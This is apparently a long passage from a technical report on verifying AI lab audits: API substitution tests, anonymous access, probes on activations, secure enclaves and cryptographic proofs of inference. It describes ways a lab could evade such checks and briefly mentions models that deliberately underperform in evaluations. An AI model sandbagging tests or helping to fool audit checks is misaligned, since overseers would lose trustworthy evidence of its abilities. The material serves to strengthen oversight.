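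Later tests detect smaller changes, but most require the auditor to run the genuine model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, ask a service 100 questions once each and ask their own copy of the model each question 100 times. They score every answer by how predictable its words are to the genuine model, and note where the service's answer ranks among the 100 others. If the models are the same, the ranks spread evenly from lowest to highest. The questions come from real conversations, so a provider is unlikely to recognize them as a test. The test reliably caught hidden system prompts that told a model to ignore its safety rules. It missed most versions compressed to 8 bits per number, which differ very little from the original.

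Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, deal with a problem that causes many false alarms. Honest providers run the same model with different settings, such as the "temperature", which controls how random the choice of words is. These settings shift all the answers a little, whereas a substitute model produces a few that are very unlikely to have come from the genuine one. For an answer with tokens t = 1, 2 and so on, Mei and colleagues calculate

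z = Σ(s_t − H_t) / √(Σσ_t²),

where s_t is how much the token surprises the genuine model (the negative logarithm of its probability), H_t is the surprise the model would expect on average at that point, and σ_t² is the variance of the surprise. They choose the temperature that brings the average z of all the answers closest to zero, which removes the general shift. They then count the answers with a z above 3 and raise the alarm if there are more than honest settings would produce.

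The test used 200 questions and cost less than 16 cents in fees. It wrongly flagged each of 26 honest services at most 7 percent of the time. When one answer in ten came from a substitute model, the test detected the substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute model and request type. Mei and colleagues tried adapted versions of the two older tests on short answers, with the same allowance for honest settings, and these detected no substitutions.

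The test did worst at detecting the previous release of the same model. When the model's developer served that release and the answers were long, the test caught the substitution at most 7 percent of the time, even if the older release supplied a quarter of the answers. This is worrying for audits because an earlier version is one of the easiest substitutes for a lab to find. In 79 percent of trials with short answers and 99 percent with long ones, the test also flagged a service that openly adds its own system prompt. That is a false alarm for a customer checking the model's name, but an auditor would want to know about the added prompt.

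A lab might also improve the chatbot for everyone during the audit and change it back afterwards. To detect this, an auditor can use the method of Chauvin and colleagues, which needs no copy of the model. The auditor looks for inputs where two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token of the response. At the lowest temperature, a model normally gives the same first token every time, but on these inputs it sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie. For most of the services the researchers tested, finding such inputs took fewer than 1,500 requests, and repeating the check costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier methods of the same kind. The check would also flag routine updates, so the lab would have to announce them, and the auditor would have to test again after each one.

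### Buying access anonymously

All these comparisons depend on accounts that the lab can't link to the auditor. The answers are cheap. Mei and colleagues paid $29.92 for about 144,000 answers, most of them from small models. At an assumed price of $20 per million tokens, 10,000 answers of 500 tokens each from a more expensive model would cost $100.

The accounts would probably cost more than the answers. Spreading the questions over 50 subscriptions at $20 a month, so that no account attracted attention, would cost the auditor $1,000 a month. Each account also needs a believable name, address and means of payment, and someone has to manage them all. Using several accounts also helps because labs often try out changes on a fraction of their users. If one user in twenty gets a different version, there is a 92 percent chance that at least one of 50 randomly assigned accounts will get it.

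The auditor should test both the lab's own app and its service for developers, since the two may have different system prompts and safeguards. Buying access through an unofficial reseller would hide the auditor's identity, but the reseller might substitute a different model. The lab may also close accounts that are used to ask repeatedly about explosives. The audit contract should therefore let the auditor open accounts under other names and commit the lab to not trying to identify those accounts. If the lab refuses these terms, the refusal is worth reporting.

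An assessor can't subscribe to a model that the lab uses only internally. The unreleased model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, for example, had no customers. An assessor inside the lab could ask randomly chosen employees to put questions to the model through their usual tools, then compare the answers with those from the assessor's own connection. This would reveal an accidental difference, such as an outdated version on the assessor's computer. But the lab controls both connections, so it could make the answers match if it wanted to cheat.

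The auditor could also check the model the lab supplied against the logs, by asking it questions that agents or employees asked months ago and testing whether its answers resemble the recorded ones. To deceive the auditor, the lab would have to falsify the log and the model consistently, which is much harder if it committed to the log before it knew about the test.

### How much internal access is worth

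Auditors often ask to examine a model's internals as well as its answers. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) distinguish several levels of access. With black-box access, which they compare to doing biology without a microscope, an auditor sees only questions and answers. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer). With "de facto white-box" access, the auditor can run any computation on the model but can't copy it. With white-box access, the auditor gets everything.

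Labs resist giving deeper access, so Goyal and colleagues measured how much it helps compared with data and computing power. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to do the auditor's work, and varied all three resources together. At the lowest level of access, the probes received only the model's answer. Higher levels added the model's numerical score or the probabilities of its words, then its internal layers one by one, starting with the layer nearest the output. They measured data by the number of questions or transcripts, and computing power by the size of the probe.

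| Audit task | Models audited | Data | Probe size (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4–100 questions per estimate | 500–200,000 |
| Detect manipulated answers | 1,500 small classifiers | 1–1,400 questions per model | 500–100,000 |
| Detect lies | 4 language models | 100–3,000 transcripts per model | 1,200–30,000 |

The classifiers make yes-or-no decisions about invented people. In the first task, the probe estimated how much more often a classifier's decision was "yes" for one group than for another. Larger probes reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, and more questions reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smallest probes. Internal access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. A fairness gap is the difference between two averages of the model's answers, so the answers already contain the information an auditor needs. A rate of safety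 violations is also an average over answers, so internal access would probably add little to that estimate either.

In the second task, a dishonest developer received a question but reported the model's response to a different one. Goyal and colleagues chose the other question so that the answer flipped between "yes" and "no" while the model's confidence stayed about the same. They measured success by the chance that a probe gives a manipulated answer a higher suspicion score than an honest one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

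A probe given only the answers stayed at about 0.5 regardless of how much data and computing power it had. Averaged over all the other settings, the numerical score added 0.08, the last internal layer 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the first layer 0.05. The first layer is closest to the question, so it probably retains traces of which question the model was really answering. Using more than about 100 questions per model helped little, and larger probes rarely helped. Together, the gains raised the average to only about 0.69, so internal access gave the auditor useful evidence but not reliable detection.

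The third task used open models from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The probes had to distinguish honest replies from lies the models had been instructed to tell. Adding the layer nearest the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer raised it by at most 0.01. With that one layer, 100 transcripts gave a score of 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 from 3,000 transcripts without it. An auditor with less access could therefore use much more data and lose little accuracy. Goyal and colleagues recommend that regulators specify all three resources together for each kind of audit.

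That exchange may not hold outside the laboratory. With full access and all the data, the probes scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on but only 0.67 on other kinds. One of these was deliberately giving a wrong answer to a user with harmful intentions, and the probes for two models did no better than guessing on it. More training data often made results on the other kinds slightly worse.

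### From small classifiers to frontier models

Each classifier takes five numbers as input and has 865 parameters, while the largest language model in the study has 72 billion. The fairness result should still apply to large models, because the error of an average depends on how many answers there are and how much they vary, not on the size of the model.

The result on manipulated answers is less certain. The early layers of a language model also carry a lot of information about the words in the question, so a probe might detect a swapped question there too, perhaps more easily than in a classifier with five inputs. But Goyal and colleagues didn't test this on language models. They also studied swapped questions, not swapped models. If the example lab ran the auditor's actual question on a more cautious model, the question and the activations would match, so this kind of probe would have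 no mismatch to detect.

### If the lab falsifies the activations

The dishonest developer in the experiment handed over real activations from the wrong question. A lab that controls the machine could invent activations instead. For example, it could report the true first-layer activations for the auditor's question and alter the later ones until they led to the answer it wanted. Goyal and colleagues expect faking many layers to be hard, but add that an auditor would need a sophisticated probe and many samples to detect it.

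With the small classifiers, the auditor would have a good chance of catching a dishonest lab. Each number in a classifier's last internal layer depends on 16 numbers in the previous layer and one constant. The auditor can normally work out this rule from about 17 honest answers in which the number isn't zero, and any later answer that breaks the rule would expose the lab. In a language model with 70 billion parameters, a single layer can have nearly a billion parameters, so a few thousand transcripts would reveal almost nothing about the rule.

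A provider could also forge activations by training an "adapter" to turn a cheaper model's activations into imitations of the right ones. *SVIP* (2024), which presents a method for checking which open model a provider is running, considers this attack and proposes a test whose correct result depends on a secret known only to the user, so the provider doesn't know what to imitate. Setting up the test still requires the genuine model, which an auditor of a closed lab doesn't have.

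The finding that access matters most for detecting manipulation therefore holds only if the activations are genuine. Even genuine activations can't show that customers use the same model, because a substitute model's layers are also consistent with one another.

An auditor can get around both problems by combining de facto white-box access with anonymous accounts. The lab commits to one set of model weights, and the auditor runs its own program on them instead of accepting activations that the lab has computed. The auditor then collects answers through ordinary accounts and uses Mei and colleagues' test to check whether they would be surprising if they came from those weights. This would reveal whether the lab had supplied a very different model for the audit, but a close relative, such as the previous release, might still pass. The auditor's program runs on the lab's computers, so its results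 are only as reliable as the evidence, from secure hardware or a cryptographic proof, that the lab didn't interfere.

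## Running evaluations in secure hardware or with a cryptographic proof

The example lab's auditor has written 1,000 difficult questions and wants to know how often the model breaks the safety rule when answering them. The lab won't hand over the model's weights, and the auditor doesn't want the lab to see the questions. A secure enclave, a sealed part of a processor, can run the test and sign the score. Or the lab can run the test itself and provide a cryptographic proof that it did the calculation correctly.

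### From encrypted weights to a signed score

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a working version with enclaves in Amazon's cloud. An audit with their system goes as follows:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test program and the questions. The lab sees neither.
2. The enclave starts from a published software image and generates a public and a private encryption key. The private key never leaves the enclave.
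3. The hardware signs an attestation that contains the image's fingerprint and the public key.
4. The lab and the auditor compare the fingerprint with that of the published software, which anyone can rebuild, and check the signature with the hardware maker's public key.
5. The lab uploads its weights, encrypted so that only the enclave can read them. The auditor does the same with the test program and the questions.
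6. The enclave runs the test program in a sandbox, a compartment from which it can't interfere with the rest of the enclave, and produces a single score.
7. The hardware signs a second attestation, which ties the score to the fingerprints of the weights, the program and the questions. The enclave publishes it in a public log.

The lab could still load a more cautious model at step 5, but the fingerprint in the log would then differ from the one the lab had committed to.

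Schnabl and colleagues tried this on Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. Their enclaves had little memory and no access to GPUs, the chips that normally run AI models, so the researchers compressed the model to 4 bits per number and ran it on ordinary processor cores. It handled 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a GPU. A hundred thousand tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, 48 times the $0.12 they cost on the GPU. Most of the difference came from doing without a GPU, since the enclave itself slightly more than doubled the cost of using processor cores. They expected an enclave with a GPU to cost about five times as much as ordinary use. When they wrote, such enclaves were limited to one GPU, too few for the largest models.

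Compression also changed the model being tested. The compressed model answered 51.4 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 58.9 percent for the original. On another test, it gave toxic answers in 2.4 percent of cases, compared with 2.6 percent for the original. But a rate based on 500 prompts has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, so the true rates could differ by much more. The enclave can attest that it made the compressed model from the full one, but not that the two models behave alike.

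The large labs now have their own reasons to put whole models in enclaves. Miller (2026) reports in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that OpenAI is testing a service that sends users' prompts in encrypted form to protected machines with GPUs, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic had published papers on the idea. If a lab already serves its model this way, an auditor could test it on the same kind of hardware without compressing it first.

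### What the hardware's signature depends on

An enclave replaces trust in the lab with trust in the company that made the hardware. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) lists three points where that trust could fail: the chip maker's root keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to side channels. Anyone who stole a root key could sign a false score. A side channel is indirect evidence of what the enclave is doing, such as timing or a pattern in encrypted memory. Schnabl and colleagues cite published attacks that involved monitoring encrypted memory, interrupting the processor at chosen moments or disrupting how it handles memory addresses. Since an attestation identifies the firmware and the image, an auditor can at least reject versions with known flaws.

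Physical attacks are a greater concern in an audit than in ordinary cloud computing, because a lab that owns the machine could have months of unsupervised access to it. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, NVIDIA states that the protection on its H100 GPUs does not cover "sophisticated physical attacks". The auditor should therefore ask for a machine in a data centre that the lab doesn't own. The lab would give up little secrecy, because its weights stay encrypted in transit and in memory.

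The hardware maker also has to be independent of the lab. Amazon both designed and hosted the enclaves that Schnabl and colleagues used. That would be acceptable for an audit of most labs, but Amazon also develops AI models, and an audit of those would depend on trusting Amazon. Song says this kind of attestation doesn't cover Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, so a lab that uses them would have to move its model to other hardware for the test.

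Running the same test on enclaves from several makers makes the score more reliable but the secrets less safe. Suppose the lab has a 5 percent chance of secretly breaking each of three enclaves, independently of the others. It would have about a 0.01 percent chance of being able to forge all three scores. But an outsider with the same odds against each enclave would have a 14 percent chance of getting the weights and the questions from at least one of them.

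Secrets can also leak from a service that uses enclaves. Miller describes how the security researcher HD Moore recently planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who tried to use them. OpenRouter, a company that passes prompts on to many providers, disconnected three providers, apparently including one that works only with enclaves. That doesn't prove anyone broke an enclave, because a prompt can also leak from the software around it. An auditor could use the same trick by hiding a fake password among the test questions. If somebody tried it, the auditor would know the questions had leaked.

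### Turning a model's calculation into a checkable statement

A cryptographic proof doesn't require trust in a chip maker. In 2024 Waiwitlikhit and colleagues published ZKAudit, an early system for proving answers to audit questions about a model the company has cryptographically committed to, and demonstrated it on image classifiers and simple recommendation systems. Godinot and colleagues note that methods like this need the company's active cooperation and can take a lot of computing, which for years ruled them out for large language models.

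To produce a proof, the lab first has to express the model's computation in exact arithmetic. AI models normally use floating-point numbers, which have limited precision, so a sum can come out slightly differently if the computer adds the terms in another order. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) replaces floating-point numbers with whole numbers and fixes every rounding step, so each combination of prompt and random seed has exactly one correct answer.

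Next, the lab records every intermediate result. Each multiplication becomes an equation that the recorded numbers must satisfy. For steps that are hard to write as equations, such as exponentials, the lab proves that each recorded input-output pair appears in a fixed table. In Solberg's test on Qwen2.5, an open model with 32 billion parameters, a text of 4,096 tokens required commitments to 117 billion numbers, including the weights.

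Nobody can check that many numbers one by one. A method called sumcheck reduces a claim about a long sum to a claim about a single value. Suppose one step of the model adds up four products, 3, 1, 4 and 2, and the lab claims that the total is 10. The formula

g(x, y) = 3 + x − 2y

gives these four numbers when x and y are each 0 or 1. The check takes two rounds:

1. The lab adds g(x, 0) and g(x, 1) and sends the result, 4 + 2x. The auditor checks that the values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 10, then picks a random x, say 5. The lab's claim is now that g(5, 0) and g(5, 1) add up to 14.
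2. The lab sends g(5, y), which is 8 − 2y. The auditor checks that the values at y = 0 and y = 1 add up to 14, then picks a random y, say 3. The claim is now that g(5, 3) is 2.

The auditor checks this last value against the lab's commitment. If the lab had claimed a total of 11, it would have had to send a false line in the first round. Two different lines cross at most once, so a random x would almost certainly leave the lab with another false claim to defend, and the final check would expose it. Each extra round doubles the number of products the proof can cover, so 30 rounds are enough for a billion. In practice, the lab takes the random numbers from a hash of its earlier messages, so it can write the whole proof without waiting for the auditor.

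Solberg's arithmetic is modulo a prime of about 2.1 billion, so a larger total would wrap around, and a false calculation might then satisfy the equations. The system therefore also proves that the numbers are small enough to prevent wrapping.

### The cost of proving 1,000 answers

Proofs have become much faster. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. At that rate, proving 1,000 answers of 512 tokens each would take 43 years. The paper also repeats an estimate that zkLLM, a system from 2024, would need 18 days to prove one answer of 2,000 tokens from a model with 13 billion parameters, assuming a separate proof for every token. Solberg's system instead produces a single proof after the answer is complete, covering the prompt and the whole answer.

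On a single GPU, Solberg proved 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds for 6.4 cents. That is about 23 milliseconds per token, or 50 times as long as running the same model. If each question and its answer total 1,024 tokens, proving a 1,000-question test would take about 6.4 hours and cost about $16. The auditor would receive roughly 33 gigabytes of proofs and could check them in about 80 minutes on one processor core.

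Anthropic's system, FlashProve, handles a much larger model. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) presents it as a way for a provider to commit to a model and prove that each response came from that model. According to Solberg's comparison of the two systems, FlashProve runs at about 111 tokens per second on one H100 with a version of Llama 4 Maverick that has 400 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times.

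The table applies the published speeds to 1,000 questions of 1,024 tokens each. The FlashProve cost assumes a GPU price of $3 per hour.

| Method | Model | Time on one machine | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU without any guarantee (Schnabl and colleagues) | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 1.4 hours | $1 |
| Enclave without a GPU (Schnabl and colleagues) | The same, compressed | 6.4 days | $59 |
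| Proof (Solberg) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 6.4 hours | $16 |
| Proof (FlashProve) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 2.6 hours | $8 |

The enclave was slowest only because it had no GPU. FlashProve's figure is for its default setting, in which each proof checks one token, the model's most probable next token. That is enough for a multiple-choice question with a one-letter answer, but not for a written answer.

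Estimating the example lab's violation rate from ordinary questions would take more answers, about 20,000 to tell 0.1 percent from 0.04 percent, as in the random sample described earlier. With Solberg's system, these would take 5.4 days and cost $320. Each answer costs more when a model reasons at length. A thousand answers of 16,384 tokens each would take 4.6 days and cost $280. For a model ten times as large, they would take about 46 days and cost $2,800 if the time grew in proportion to size. Memory is a tighter limit than money, because a single sequence of 32,000 tokens needed more memory than Solberg's GPU had.

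Spot checks can take very little time. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof of a model with 7 billion parameters. The paper's own method takes a few milliseconds, because the lab commits to all the intermediate results but reveals only those on one path through the network. The check could miss a change elsewhere in the network. Each proof also reveals the weights along the path, so the method doesn't suit a lab that wants to keep its model secret.

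### A whole-number copy of the model

The lab proves things about a slightly altered version of the model it normally runs. Solberg's whole-number version of Qwen2.5 gave the same most likely next token as the original at only 86 percent of positions in a test text. Whole-number versions of two newer Qwen models scored within two percentage points of the originals on tests of knowledge and mathematics. These averages don't show whether a model and its whole-number version refuse the same dangerous requests.

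The lab could solve this by giving customers the whole-number version as well. Solberg wrote software for that. When it handles 32 conversations at a time, it generates text at 79 percent of the speed of a standard 8-bit version. A lab with a large business would probably not accept that loss of speed for an audit.

Song instead proposes to leave the ordinary model unchanged and prove that randomly chosen pieces of its calculation are correct within normal rounding error. In an early test, the proof took 450 seconds for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. By default, the provider can skip just under half of the computation or replace just under half of the tokens without being caught. Song chose that limit to catch providers who save money by using a cheaper model, and explicitly does not aim to catch small changes to the text.

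Safety auditors should worry about small changes to a model's output. The lab could force the first ten tokens of a 300-token answer to read as a refusal, and the model would usually continue refusing. Only about 3 percent of the tokens would break the rule for choosing them. Lowering the limit on such tokens from half to a tenth would make the proof take 6.6 times as much work and still not catch this.

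A lab could also cheat through the way the model's words are chosen. Solberg points out that FlashProve accepts an answer that stops early as a valid shorter answer, so a lab could cut off a harmful reply after its harmless beginning. FlashProve also doesn't check the random choices behind an answer. An optional setting checks every token, but its looser standard may accept several answers to the same question. If a model breaks the rule in 10 percent of its answers to difficult questions, a lab that generated two answers to each question and proved the safer one could report about 1 percent. Solberg's proof covers where the answer stops, and it takes the random seed from a number the auditor supplies.

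### Keeping the weights and the questions secret

A proof hides the weights from the auditor only if it is zero-knowledge. Solberg's proofs are not zero-knowledge, so each one reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal them all. Each proof covers four questions, so an audit with 20,000 questions uses 5,000 proofs, and an auditor could reconstruct the model after four monthly audits. Solberg therefore recommends the system only for models whose weights are already public. FlashProve's proofs do hide the weights, and one commitment to the weights can serve up to 688,127 batches of requests, far more than an audit needs.

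A cryptographic proof of this kind doesn't hide the questions from the lab, because the lab has to run the model on them. Private information retrieval can hide which answers the auditor reads, but the lab still sees every question. If the lab commits to its weights before it sees the questions, it can't use them to prepare that model. But it can train its next model on them, so the auditor has to write new questions for every audit.

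An enclave can keep both the lab's weights and the auditor's program secret, but the lab then has to let a program it hasn't seen run on its weights. A dishonest auditor could write one that returned pieces of the model instead of a score. The enclave's published software should therefore release only one number within fixed limits. A whole number from 0 to 1,000 carries about ten bits, and even the compressed Llama model is about 32 billion bits, so copying it this way would take more than three billion audits.

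An auditor could also use the two methods to check each other by splitting the questions at random into two groups, running one in the enclave and giving the other to the lab to run with a cryptographic proof. If somebody has broken the enclave to improve the score, the violation rate measured there will be lower than the rate the lab proves. About 300 questions in each group are usually enough to tell a rate of 4 percent from one of 10 percent. The lab learns only the questions it is given to run.

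### Test programs that the lab has to approve

*How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)*, from the privacy software non-profit OpenMined, describes a method that gives the model's owner more control. The lab puts its real records on a server, along with mock records in the same format. The auditor downloads the mock records, writes a program that works on them and submits it. The lab reviews the code, and if it approves, the program runs on the real records and the auditor receives only the result. An auditor could use this method to count violations in the example lab's million conversations without reading any of them.

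Programs need some review, since one could print the conversations instead of counting the violations. US government data centres follow a similar procedure for researchers who work with confidential statistics. But a lab with the right to approve programs can also refuse questions, and so steer an audit.

The lab also holds the real records, so it can run a program privately before deciding whether to allow it. Suppose the auditor submits ten programs, each for a different safety rule. The lab runs them all, approves the seven with reassuring results and rejects the other three on privacy grounds. All seven published figures are correct, but together they make the lab look safer than it is. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures instead of confirming those a company has selected. Auditors can't do this if the company can veto each measure after seeing the result.

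The contract could let the lab refuse only programs that would reveal private text or weights, and let the auditor publish every refusal. The lab could also approve the programs in January for all of that year's logs, before it knows the results. OpenMined also allows automatic approval. For instance, the server could accept any program whose only output is a count with differentially private noise.

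OpenMined would use enclaves to add data from outside the lab. Hospital records, for example, could show whether people who followed a chatbot's medical advice came to harm, which the lab may not know. Each owner of the data could veto a request. If five organisations each independently approved nine requests in ten, only 59 percent of requests would go ahead.

Approving the code doesn't verify the records. If the lab has deleted some violations from a log, even a perfect program will count too few.

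### What a valid score leaves open

A signed or proved score applies only to the model with a particular commitment, and customers may be using another. With the enclaves of Schnabl and colleagues, each answer to a customer can carry an attestation that it came from the audited model. Proving every answer cryptographically would multiply the lab's computing by 40 or more, but proving one conversation in a thousand, picked at random by an auditor, would add only about 4 to 10 percent. Without attestations or proofs, the auditor has to compare answers statistically, as in the previous section. System prompts and separate safety filters need the same checks, because a proof about the model alone doesn't cover them.

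The score will be just as valid even if the questions are too easy or all in English. Outsiders can't judge questions they can't see. Once the auditor has replaced a set of questions, it can publish the old ones, and anyone can check them against the fingerprint in the attestation.

Even a verified evaluation may not show everything a model can do. Schnabl and colleagues mention models that deliberately underperform in tests, and a proof that such a model gave a weak answer would still be valid. Song likewise offers no protection against a model that chooses to cut its own reasoning short. The lab can also hold a model back by allowing it little time to reason, no tools or only one attempt. All of these make a model look safer in a test of whether it can help build a weapon. The auditor should therefore set the reasoning time, tools and number of attempts, include them in the attested program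 or the proved statement, and try several ways of drawing out the model's full ability.

An evaluation also needs a way to grade the answers. A short program can mark multiple-choice questions, and it adds almost no computation to a proof. Written answers usually need a person or another AI model. If the lab runs a grading model under proof, that model has to process each question and answer again, which roughly doubles the computation when the grader is as large as the model under test. The lab would also know which grader was used and could train its chatbot to write answers that the grader scores highly. In an enclave, the auditor can load a grader that the lab has never seen. But a proof or an attestation shows only that a particular grader produced a given grade, not that the grade was correct.

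For most tests, the auditor can avoid this problem by grading the answers itself. The answers respond to the auditor's own questions, so they contain no customer's private conversation, and the lab's proof can cover just the text. Grading under proof or in an enclave is worth the trouble when the auditor shouldn't see the answers, such as when they may contain working instructions for a weapon. The auditor could then have a vetted expert re-grade a small random sample on the lab's premises.
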